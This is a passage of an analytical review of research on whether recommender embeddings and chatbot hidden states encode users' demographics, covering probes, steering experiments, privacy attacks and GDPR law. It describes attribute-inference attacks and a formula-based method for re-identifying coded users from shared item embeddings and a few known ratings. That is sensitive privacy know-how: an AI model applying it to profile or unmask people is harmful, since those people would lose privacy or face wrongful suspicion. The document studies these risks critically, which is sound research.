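Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *On Learning Associations of Faces and Voices*, give a good early example of checking a plot against classifiers. Their vectors represent recordings of celebrities rather than users of a service, but the method is the same. They trained two networks together, one for faces and one for voices, so that a voice's vector would be closer to the vector of the speaker's face than to that of someone else's face. They used no demographic labels in training, and labelled the 250 people in the test set by hand afterwards.

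In t-SNE plots of 1,000 samples, gender formed the clearest clusters. Age was also visible, especially in the face vectors, where age increased from bottom to top and gender varied from side to side. First language and ethnicity formed only small, scattered clusters.

Kim and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the original vectors, using a score for which 50% is chance. The classifiers trained on face vectors scored 99.4% for gender and 65.4% for first language. For ethnicity, which the plot had not shown, they scored 84.6% for Black people, 82.5% for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, and 72% for white people. The classifiers trained on voice vectors scored lower, with 90.4% for gender, 69.6% for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, and close to chance for Black people and for first language.

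The researchers rightly warned that a lack of clusters does not rule out encoded information, but their ethnicity scores are probably too high. The test set contains only one American Indian person, and the classifier for that group scored 84.5% on faces. With only one person in the group, the classifier could be trained and tested on it only if that person's recordings appeared in both the training and the test data. If the researchers split the other groups in the same way, the classifiers could score well partly by recognising individuals. This matters most for small groups, such as the 10 Asian people and Pacific Islanders and the 19 Black people. The gender result is more reliable because it is based on 150 men and 100 women.

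Kim and colleagues also report evidence about whether the model uses the attribute, which most of these studies lack. Given a voice and two faces, the model picked the right face 78.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 62.9% when both faces had the same gender, but only to 76.4% when both had the same ethnicity. The second drop is small partly because most of the people are white, so random pairs often share an ethnicity anyway. If we allow for this, the model was right about 95% of the time when the faces differed in gender and about 81% of the time when they differed in ethnicity. It relied heavily on gender and only a little on ethnicity, which fits the plots. In this case, the t-SNE plots seem to have shown what mattered most to the task and hidden information that mattered less.

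### Annotators

Studies of annotators seem to contradict one another about demographics. Much of the conflict disappears once we look at what each vector contains.

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents each annotator with two vectors. The first is learned during training to predict that person's labels. The second is the average of the vectors for all the labels the person assigned. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators and five labels from very negative to very positive, these averages formed visible clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters, five, by looking at the plot, found the clusters with k-means, and reported that the prevalent demographic features varied significantly between them.

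An average of this kind depends only on how often someone used each label. Two people who each called half the texts positive and half negative would have identical vectors even if they disagreed about every text. The clusters are therefore groups of people with similar labeling habits, such as avoiding the extreme labels. Such habits may well vary with age or culture. But the main text gives no significance test, and the most common feature in a cluster can change when its membership changes slightly. With five clusters and several features, some clusters would differ in their most common features by chance. The study gives a reason to look for a link with demographics, but it doesn't establish one.

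In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how toxic a person will find a sentence, learning a free vector for each annotator. They report in a single line of the appendix that they tried to cluster these vectors with PCA and that demographics did not separate them linearly.

PCA is a weak test of linear separation, because it can leave out a low-variance group difference that a linear probe would find. A simpler explanation for the missing clusters is that the vectors probably encoded little about the annotators at all, including their demographics. Each annotator had rated only 20 sentences, and adding the vectors reduced the average error on a five-point scale only from the baseline's 0.81 to 0.80.

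The same annotators also answered a survey on topics such as which social media they used and whether they had seen toxic comments. From these answers, Jaggi and colleagues predicted gender with 63% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 52%. They predicted race with 47% accuracy against a baseline of 9%, but that baseline is doubtful because the largest group can only be as small as 9% if there are at least 12 groups. For LGBT status, accuracy was 38%, far below the baseline of 81%. The survey answers therefore seem to reveal gender to some extent, but the other results are hard to interpret.

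As noted earlier, *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (August 2026) found no significant link between behavioural clusters and demographics. Its formal tests make it better evidence than either of the earlier studies, but 348 annotators is a small sample. If two equal clusters differed by 11 percentage points in their share of women, about the gap implied by PrivNet's V-measure, a test on 348 people would miss the difference about 45% of the time. The study also tested one attribute at a time, so it could overlook a difference that appears only among, say, older women. A strong link between cluster and gender is unlikely in these data, but a weak one remains possible.

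*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (April 2026) shows the clearest separation of all the plots, between white and nonwhite annotators. It has the same limitation as the weight-loss plot, because demographic features were inputs.

### What makes a case informative

Sharp clusters are not a reliable sign of a trustworthy result, since some of the clearest plots came from models that had received the attribute as an input. The informative studies kept the attribute out of the model and then measured it in the original vectors. Wu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Hu and Yang (for their unprotected model) did both. Comparing models, as Sankar did, can also suggest where the information came from, which a single score can't.

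Even the better studies can leave out the majority baseline, which is the score from always guessing the more common gender. Readers can calculate it for *Author2Vec* from the numbers of men and women, but Hu and Yang don't give those counts for Foursquare, so we can't tell whether the attacker learned more than which gender was more common.

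## Whether chatbots' internal states represent the user's demographics

A chatbot can work without a stored vector for each user because it computes something similar from the conversation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector for every token. Each vector depends on all the earlier tokens, so the last token's vector can reflect anything the user has typed. The model uses this vector to choose the next token of its reply. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, which Meta released in 2023, the vector has 5,120 numbers.

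*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, so its hidden states must have carried something from the first message that affected the second answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for all such inferences a language model makes about a user.

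A chatbot's hidden state, unlike a recommender's embedding, also contains the topic, the current request and the wording of the latest sentence. A probe that predicts gender from the hidden state may be using any of these.

### Probes on role-played conversations

Much of the later work builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status but found no suitable dataset, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user with an assigned attribute.

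Chen and colleagues read gender from Llama-2-Chat-13B by adding the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and recording the model's internal state at the final token. They did the same for the other attributes. They then trained a linear probe for each group at each layer on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest. These "reading probes" were right 94 to 98% of the time at the best layer. Separate "control probes" used the state at the end of the user's own message and were slightly less accurate.

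Garg checked how much of the probes' accuracy the wording alone could explain. He trained classifiers on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters, without any language model. Their accuracy is the baseline for the probes.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5 text and tested on Llama text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
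| Age (four groups) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender (two groups) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education (three groups) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status (three groups) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's score is within the margin of error of the wording classifier's score. The wording classifier scored nearly the same on the user's messages alone as on the full conversations, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote. This is unsurprising, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender.

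The last column shows lower accuracy when one model wrote the training conversations and another wrote the test conversations. Garg concludes that the classifiers had partly learned the first model's style. That may be true for age and socioeconomic status, but it explains little of the drop for gender. A classifier trained and tested on Llama's conversations reached only 0.77 for gender, so the men and women Llama simulated were harder to tell apart.

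Garg's result undermines the probes' accuracy as evidence that Llama-2-Chat infers its user's demographics. A probe could score 0.98 on states that only record which words the user typed. Chen and colleagues took the rise in accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But the added sentence ends with the same token in every conversation, so before the first layer the vector at that token contains nothing about the user. Accuracy would rise as later layers brought in the user's words, even if the model inferred nothing from them.

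Garg acknowledges that the result doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. The result also doesn't undermine the experiments in which Chen and colleagues changed the hidden state and observed different answers, because word frequencies can't predict the effect of such a change.

A better test of what a probe detects would use training and test data with different wording clues. Garg found an example in published probes that classify statements as true or false. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier trained on the same comparisons did no better than chance. He reports no such test for the user-attribute probes.

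Chen and colleagues tested their probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 people had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64, so always guessing "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time. The probes had no information about who had signed up, but their accuracy is still weak evidence that they could distinguish these people from one another.

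### Stereotyped cues and stated identities

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, the user opened by stating an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and in others the user did not. The conversation then continued for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, using either neutral items, such as bread, or items stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup.

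The researchers trained their probes only on the opening messages and included "no information" as a possible answer. This avoids much of the problem that Garg found, because a classifier that relied on wording and was trained on sentences like "I am a 16-year-old" would learn almost nothing it could apply to a mention of miso soup.

The probes nevertheless responded to the stereotypes. For Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items and 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted "Asian" in 24.6% of the stereotyped conversations and none of the neutral ones. The probes were not fully reliable outside their training data, though. In neutral conversations, the age probes for both models drifted towards "child".

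Asking a chatbot directly was a poor way to detect these inferences. When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes but did not always remove it. When users stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. After such conversations, Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often than after neutral ones when asked for advice or creative writing in which gender mattered. The increase ranged from 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points, depending on the genders involved.

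### Real conversations

Real users seldom give such clear clues to their demographics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of real conversations from users who had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset provided 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States, most of which began with a prompt chosen from a list.

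The researchers first asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer the demographics of PRISM users. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each user has one label and the model picks one option.

| Attribute | Always the largest group | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi's margin over the largest group (points) | Random guess |
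|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 58.9% | 70.4% | +11.5 | 50.0% |
| Gender | 49.8% | 58.6% | +8.8 | 33.3% |
| Marital status | 59.3% | 58.3% | −1.0 | 25.0% |
| Religion | 59.9% | 58.8% | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Age | 52.8% | 50.5% | −2.3 | 33.3% |
| Ethnicity | 73.2% | 68.4% | −4.8 | 25.0% |
| Education | 59.7% | 33.0% | −26.7 | 33.3% |

Kimi beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency. It predicted common groups such as "male" and "native speaker" too often. The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode to reduce computing costs, so Kimi might do better with it on.

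A model's hidden states may encode information that doesn't appear in its answers, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes slightly outperformed both baselines in some of the later layers for almost every attribute. Their best macro-F1, which averages F1 equally over the groups, was about 0.4 with all groups included and about 0.7 with two groups of equal size. Macro-F1 is also an easier comparison than the one used for Kimi, because always guessing the largest group scores badly on it. English proficiency was again the easiest attribute to predict.

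Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce got a similar result for gender with a more flexible method. They trained a second language model to answer questions about the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. On PRISM, the second model identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked Llama directly.

The decoder was better at predicting how Llama would treat the user. Choi and colleagues had Llama write an obituary or a Wikipedia infobox for each user, and another model judged which gender Llama had assumed. They call this the "revealed belief". The decoder matched it 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' real genders. A probe trained on true labels can therefore miss a model of the user that is consistent but wrong. The revealed belief matters more for explaining the chatbot's answers, although a privacy audit depends more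 on the true label.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built what is in effect an explicit user embedding for a chatbot. They used two copies of the same model. The first read a conversation, and a linear map compressed its hidden state into 128 numbers. A second map added those numbers to the hidden state of the other copy, which received only a multiple-choice question about the user. They trained the two maps so that the second copy gave the same answers the model gives after reading the conversation. The 128 numbers therefore had to encode whatever the model had inferred about the user, whether or not it was correct.

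The experiment also tested whether probes trained on artificial clues work on ordinary conversations. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these probes had a macro-F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on more conversations of the same kind, but 0.39 to 0.43 on the researchers' "natural" data, where the labels were the model's own answers about the user. Probes trained on the natural data scored 0.70 to 0.72 on it. About half of that data consists of adversarial prompts from a safety dataset, so it doesn't closely represent ordinary conversation. Still, the drop is a good reason to doubt that a probe trained on role-play or self-introductions will work on real users.

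Most of this evidence comes from small models. A 2026 study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model learned to describe a hidden state in words, and another learned to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions mentioned user traits such as gender. They may contain errors, because training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

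### Topic and the chatbot's answers

If hidden states encode demographics only weakly, most of the differences in the advice users receive probably have another cause. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

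The researchers then used regression to find which features of a conversation best predicted the answers. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job hunting or tight budgets. With Gemma, the salaries recommended to two people discussing the same topic differed by about $1,483 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,508 if they did not. For people discussing different topics, the figures were $1,677 and $1,681.

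Topic is related to demographics. Younger PRISM users, for example, asked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. But adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic features by a median of only 15%, so topic seems to account for a modest part of the already small demographic differences.

### Why changing the state is stronger evidence

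A successful probe is weak evidence that a chatbot uses a demographic attribute in its answers. For example, a probe might predict "young" from the chatbot's hidden states when users ask about job hunting, and the chatbot might recommend lower salaries to the same users. The probe's predictions would then correlate with the recommendations even if the model represented job hunting but not age. An intervention changes only the hidden state and keeps the conversation the same, so any difference in the answer must result from that change.

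Chen and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the hidden states in ten layers while Llama-2-Chat wrote its answer. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards each of two contrasting groups and had GPT-4 match the two answers to the groups. Guessing would be right half the time, but with the control probes GPT-4 was right for all 30 questions on age and on education, 28 on gender and 29 on socioeconomic status. When they steered towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before.

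The reading probes predicted every attribute more accurately than the control probes, but they steered the answers less well, succeeding 80 to 93% of the time. The direction that best decodes an attribute is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects the output.

These interventions show that shifting Llama-2-Chat's internal state along the directions changes its answers, but they don't show exactly what the directions represent. The "female" direction comes from role-played conversations, so it may include clothes and hobbies as well as gender. Researchers also choose how far to shift the state, and may shift it further than a normal conversation would.

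Holmov and colleagues tried to change Llama 3.1 8B's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, for example from "male" to "female", by steering the model with a 128-number vector. This succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random control vectors of the same length. Steering also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average, so it was not very selective.

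In the stereotype experiments, Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to correct the models. Steering towards the user's stated group worked well, with every model ranking that group as most likely in more than 77% of cases by the end of the conversation. When users hadn't stated a group, the researchers steered towards "no information", but the models' advice and stories generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe's training examples of "no information" were openings in which users didn't describe themselves, so its direction may capture the lack of a self-description and leave inferences from food or hobbies in place.

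## Privacy: inferring attributes from an embedding

Even if a user leaves the gender field blank, someone may be able to infer their gender from their embedding. How much this matters depends on who holds the embedding, what else they know about the platform's users, and how often their guesses would be right.

### Who could make the inference

The platform already holds the vectors, and *Recommending with an Agenda* treats it as the possible attacker. Some users tell a film site their gender or political views, and the site can train on their data to infer the same facts about users who chose not to say. When it asks a new user to rate films, it can start with those that men and women rate most differently. In most of the tests, ratings gathered this way predicted the user's other ratings about as well as ratings of randomly chosen films did, so the user would be unlikely to notice.

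Business partners may also hold the vectors. Beková and Alves (2026) note in *Encoded but Exposed* that companies frequently share user and item embeddings with outside service providers, and that people often think of embeddings as private because nobody can read them directly. PrivNet, described earlier, was developed in response to this kind of transfer. Someone who steals a copy of the database also gets the vectors.

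Any of these attackers must also know the true attribute of some of the users to train a probe. Labels from a different platform don't help, because a probe trained on one set of vectors won't work on another. But the attacker may not need many labels. In the Reddit data discussed earlier, 480 labelled users were enough to predict gender with a weighted F1 of about 0.90.

The result is a guess, with a probability, about each remaining user. If the vectors come with names or email addresses, the attacker can act on the guesses immediately, for example by targeting advertisements. If they come with random codes, the attacker first has to work out which person each vector belongs to.

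### Why a plot is a poor measure of the risk

Testing a probe on users it has not seen measures the risk of attribute inference directly, because an attacker would do the same. A t-SNE plot can miss information that a probe would find. It also gives no error rate, so even if it shows women clustering together, it doesn't show someone worried about their own privacy how likely an attacker is to be right about them.

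### An early demonstration on MovieLens

In 2018, Resheff and colleagues trained a recommender, without demographic information, to rank the films a user had watched above the films they hadn't. They then trained a small neural network to predict gender and age bracket from the recommender's user vectors, and tested it by cross-validation.

| Numbers per user vector | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy (seven brackets) |
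|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.0% | 41.3% |
| 20 | 77.6% | 44.2% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 44.9% |
| Majority baseline | 71.7% | 34.7% |

The rise with vector size is less than one percentage point for gender, which could be chance with 6,040 users. For age it is 3.6 points, which is less likely to be chance.

Resheff and colleagues also argue mathematically that some leakage is unavoidable. Let v be the outcome that the recommender tries to predict, such as whether a user will like a film, let v̂ be its prediction, and let d be the demographic attribute. H(v|d) is the uncertainty about v that remains once we know d. I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, meaning how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. They prove that

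if I(v; v̂) > H(v|d), then I(v̂; d) > 0

A sufficiently accurate prediction must contain some information about the attribute. With the film vectors fixed, the prediction depends only on the user vector p, so p contains at least as much information about the attribute as the prediction does (I(p; d) ≥ I(v̂; d)).

The proof is correct, but real recommenders seldom meet its condition. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women like a film. Our uncertainty about whether a user likes it is 1 bit, and knowing their gender lowers this only to 0.97 bits. The theorem would then apply only to a recommender that removed more than 0.97 bits of uncertainty, which means predicting correctly about 99.7% of the time. Resheff and colleagues conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks any user characteristic, but the theorem doesn't support a claim that broad.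 The evidence for leakage in practice comes from their experiment.

Resheff and colleagues then retrained the recommender adversarially, adjusting each user's vector to make gender and age harder to predict. With vectors of 10 numbers, accuracy fell to the majority baseline for both attributes, and support vector machines, decision trees and several other classifiers did no better. But with 50 numbers and a strong setting for the adversarial training, accuracy rose to 86.0% for gender and 70.3% for age, far above the accuracy from unprotected vectors. They suspect that the learning rate was too high and that training diverged. The method's use of each user's own label to decide which way to push the vector may also have contributed, because a push that overshoots could encode the label in the vector.

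### How large is a gain of six points?

An accuracy of 77.8% sounds unimpressive when always guessing "man" gets 71.7%. The attacker's errors fall from 28 per 100 users to 22.

Accuracy understates the leak because men far outnumber women. If men's and women's vectors form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, an attacker who reaches 77.8% accuracy has an AUROC of about 0.80. That attacker correctly identifies about 92% of men and 43% of women, whereas always guessing "man" identifies no women.

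An attacker also doesn't have to guess every user's gender. Under the same assumption, if they pick the 5% of users whose vectors look most female, about 300 people, around 83% of them will be women, compared with 28% of all users. That might be accurate enough for an advertiser or a blackmailer.

For comparison, *Recommending with an Agenda* reports an AUROC of 0.865 for a logistic regression that predicts gender from MovieLens users' full rating histories. Judging roughly from this figure, a vector of 50 numbers contains most of the information about gender that the full history does. Sharing the vector instead of the history would therefore give a user little protection.

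The attack works the same way for any attribute with enough labels, including ones more private than gender, which a first name often reveals. *Recommending with an Agenda* also applied the same kind of classifier to 992 Americans' ratings of 50 television shows, and it distinguished Republicans from Democrats with an AUROC of 0.778.

### Inference from recommendations and text

Resheff and colleagues suggested that, in an extreme case, a glance at the recommendations on someone's screen might be enough to infer their demographics. Later results are less alarming. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (March 2026) tested how well an analyst could predict gender on MovieLens 1M from each person's top 20 recommendations, plus varying amounts of other information. The analyst always knew the gender of 10% to 90% of the users. The table gives the results for the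 best classifier.

| What the analyst has besides the lists | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.0–71.0% |
| The recommender's own vectors for the films | 73.3–73.8% |
| The films' titles, encoded by a language model | 73.5–73.9% |
| Titles, plus the viewing records of 10–90% of users | 75.2–76.4% |

To reach the best result, 76.4%, the analyst needs far more than the target's list of recommended films. They use other people's viewing records to train a stand-in recommender whose lists resemble the real ones. They then take film vectors from it, extend each target's list from 20 films to 50 by adding similar ones, and train a classifier that learns how much weight to give each film. With the lists alone, accuracy stays below the majority baseline of 71.7%. The results in the two middle rows are about 2 points above the baseline, which is within the margin of error for a single test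 set of about 600 people.

In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) also used only recommendation lists, and they describe the signal they found as weak. Their logistic regression predicted gender on MovieLens 1M with a macro-F1 of 0.496, compared with 0.419 for always guessing "man". The signal may be even weaker than they suggest, because randomly guessing "man" for 72% of users and "woman" for the rest would score 0.50. Their region result on the music site Last.fm has the same problem, since the classifier scored 0.50 at distinguishing EU listeners from others.

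These results fit the inequality above, because a list of 20 or 50 titles can't reveal more about a user than the vector it was computed from.

Text embeddings may reveal more. Simple classifiers such as logistic regression, trained on embeddings of Reddit comments, often predict gender and age better than a naive guess. Personality is harder to predict, and the results vary considerably between subreddits. Anyone can compute embeddings of public posts with a public model, so an attacker who wants to profile the people who wrote them doesn't need a stolen database.

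### Finding the person behind a code

Replacing names with random codes protects users only if nobody can link the codes back to the names. Beková and Alves (October 2026) show how an attacker could do this, starting from embeddings of items instead of users. Many recommenders now embed a film by passing its description through a language model. A company might share these item vectors and a table of ratings, with codes in place of both film titles and user names.

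The attacker first tries to identify the films. They collect titles or plot summaries from public sources, encode them with the same language model, and match each of the company's film vectors to the public one with the highest cosine similarity. Beková and Alves measured success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct film in the attacker's ranking, so a score of 1 means the correct film always comes first. When the company's vectors came from titles and descriptions and the attacker had only titles, the score was between 0.91 and 1.00 for up to 5,000 films, depending on the language model. When the company used only descriptions and the attacker had only independently written ones, it was between 0.61 and 0.82. Books were somewhat harder to identify.

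The attacker then looks for a particular person. They might know from a conversation or a public post that a colleague gave one film five stars and another film two. For each coded user u, they compute

score(u) = Σ max S(i, j)

The sum is over the ratings the attacker knows. For each known film j, the maximum is over the coded films i to which user u gave the same rating, and S(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the two films' vectors. A user scores highly if, for every known rating, they gave the same rating to a very similar film. On MovieLens, the correct user moved quickly up the ranking as the attacker learned more ratings, and a few ratings were often enough to identify them.

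This attack recovers a person's identity rather than their gender or age, but it also gives the attacker that person's full rating history, from which they can infer demographics as before. The attacker needs to know which language model the company used. In preliminary tests, Beková and Alves could pick out the right model from a set of candidates, though this doesn't show that an attacker could identify an arbitrary model.

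### Political positions on X

Researchers test for gender and age most often, largely because datasets contain them. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examines politics instead, without access to X's embeddings.

They recruited 682 volunteers in France, whose browsers passed on the "Who to follow" suggestions that X showed them between January 2023 and May 2024, more than 2.5 million in total. X has published the general design of its recommender, which gives every account a vector of 256 numbers. The score for suggesting account t to user s is

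(φ_s + φ_r) · φ_t

where φ_s and φ_t are the vectors for the two accounts and φ_r is a vector for the type of link, such as "follow". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti started with unknown vectors and adjusted them until the suggestions and follows they had observed scored high and other pairs scored low. On data they had held back, the reconstruction told real suggestions from other accounts with an AUROC of 0.70, so it captures only part of what X's system does.

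They then looked for the direction in this space that correlated best with each attribute. The correlation was 0.887 for left–right position, 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender. The age and gender labels were software estimates based on profile pictures and text, and errors in them would lower those two correlations. Age and gender can't explain the political result, because both were at most weakly related to left–right position among these users.

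A search over 256 dimensions will always find some correlation, but with the 8,249 users whose politics Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could estimate, random labels would give only about 0.18. Overfitting therefore accounts for very little of the 0.887. A more serious concern is that the political positions and the reconstructed vectors share a source. The positions are estimated from which politicians each user follows, and the vectors also rely heavily on follows, so some of the correlation comes from this overlap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reply that X's real system also learns from follows, so it can learn politics from them too. That seems right, but they measured 0.887 on their reconstruction, and the figure for X's own vectors could be higher or lower.

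The reconstructed recommender also uses the political information. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed it, the suggested accounts became more politically varied, by about half a standard deviation, but the topics they posted about hardly changed.

This took little access, which matters for privacy. The 682 volunteers agreed to take part, but the study also covers about 26,000 other accounts that X had merely suggested to them.

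### Rare attributes and wrong guesses

Many of the attributes that people most want to keep private are uncommon, and this changes what a good probe can do. Suppose 5% of users have some attribute, and a probe flags 70% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 10,000 users:

- 500 have the attribute, and the probe flags 350 of them.
- 9,500 don't have it, and the probe flags 950 of them.

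The probe flags 1,300 people, of whom 350 have the attribute, so the probability that a flagged user has it is

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.27

Nearly three out of four flags are wrong, even though this is a strong probe. Its AUROC is about 0.90 if its scores follow bell-shaped curves.

A user flagged by the probe is more than five times as likely to have the attribute as a user picked at random, even though the probe is right only 89% of the time and always guessing "no" would be right 95% of the time. Comparing accuracy with this majority baseline is therefore a poor way to judge the privacy risk. An attacker could also set a stricter threshold. With the same bell-shaped scores, a threshold that falsely flags only 1% of the people without the attribute would still catch about 30% of those who have it, and about 61% of the flags would be correct.

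The 350 people whom the probe flags correctly lose control over a fact they may have good reason to hide, such as an illness or, in a country that punishes it, their sexual orientation. The 950 whom it flags wrongly may face the same suspicion or refusal of service over something that isn't true. They will rarely find out why, so they can't easily correct the mistake. Users whose tastes resemble the group's are the most likely to be flagged wrongly.

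A low hit rate is therefore a weak defence for a company that makes such inferences. An advertiser can profit from a list that is 27% correct, since a wrong guess wastes only an advertisement. The people on the list bear most of the harm from the errors.

### When an embedding is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, directly or indirectly.

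A platform normally stores each user's vector with their account, so for the platform the vector is personal data, even though a person can't interpret its numbers. Computing the vector is very probably profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The platform needs a legal basis for profiling, and users can always object to profiling for direct marketing.

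The law is less clear about a partner that receives vectors under random codes. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had passed comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. That depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people concerned. The board could still identify the shareholders and creditors, so it had to tell them who might receive their data.

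A partner could therefore argue that coded vectors are not personal data when the partner holds them. The work of Beková and Alves weakens that argument if the partner also receives ratings, because a few facts about a person may be enough to find that person in the table.

### When an inferred trait gets special protection

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent. The article does not list gender, age or region. The correlation of 0.887 with left–right position therefore matters more in law than even a very accurate probe for gender.

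The Court has read Article 9 broadly. In August 2022 it considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an official website published the names of some public employees' partners. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, through such a deduction. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

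If a company trains a probe and stores "left-wing" next to people's names, these rulings leave it little room to argue, even if many of the labels are wrong. Their implications are less clear for a company that only stores vectors from which someone could infer politics. A reader can make the inference from a partner's name without any tools, but nobody can make it from a vector until somebody finds labelled users and trains a probe.

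Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the dilemma this creates for regulators. If such vectors count as processing political opinions, many AI systems may be breaking the law, and regulators would have to decide how strong a correlation is too strong. If they don't count, a platform could find the political direction in its vectors and target users along it while claiming to comply. It might be sensible to apply Article 9 once a platform searches for the direction or deliberately uses it, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling, which made the company's intentions irrelevant.

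### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily have counted as personal merely because it could identify someone. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission linked this change to the Court's rulings on pseudonymised data. The change could have made it easier for companies to share pseudonymised embeddings outside the GDPR.

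The member states rejected it. Their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU describes a proposed Article 29a that would move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, would also be asked for criteria on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents outsiders from identifying people. Those criteria could matter a great deal to anyone who shares embeddings.

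The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that EU member states support an exemption for processing sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. Depending on the final wording, the exemption might cover some recommenders that learn users' political views without anyone intending it.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the two institutions reach a deal, the current Article 9 and definition of personal data still apply.

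## Fairness: when encoded demographics lead to unequal treatment

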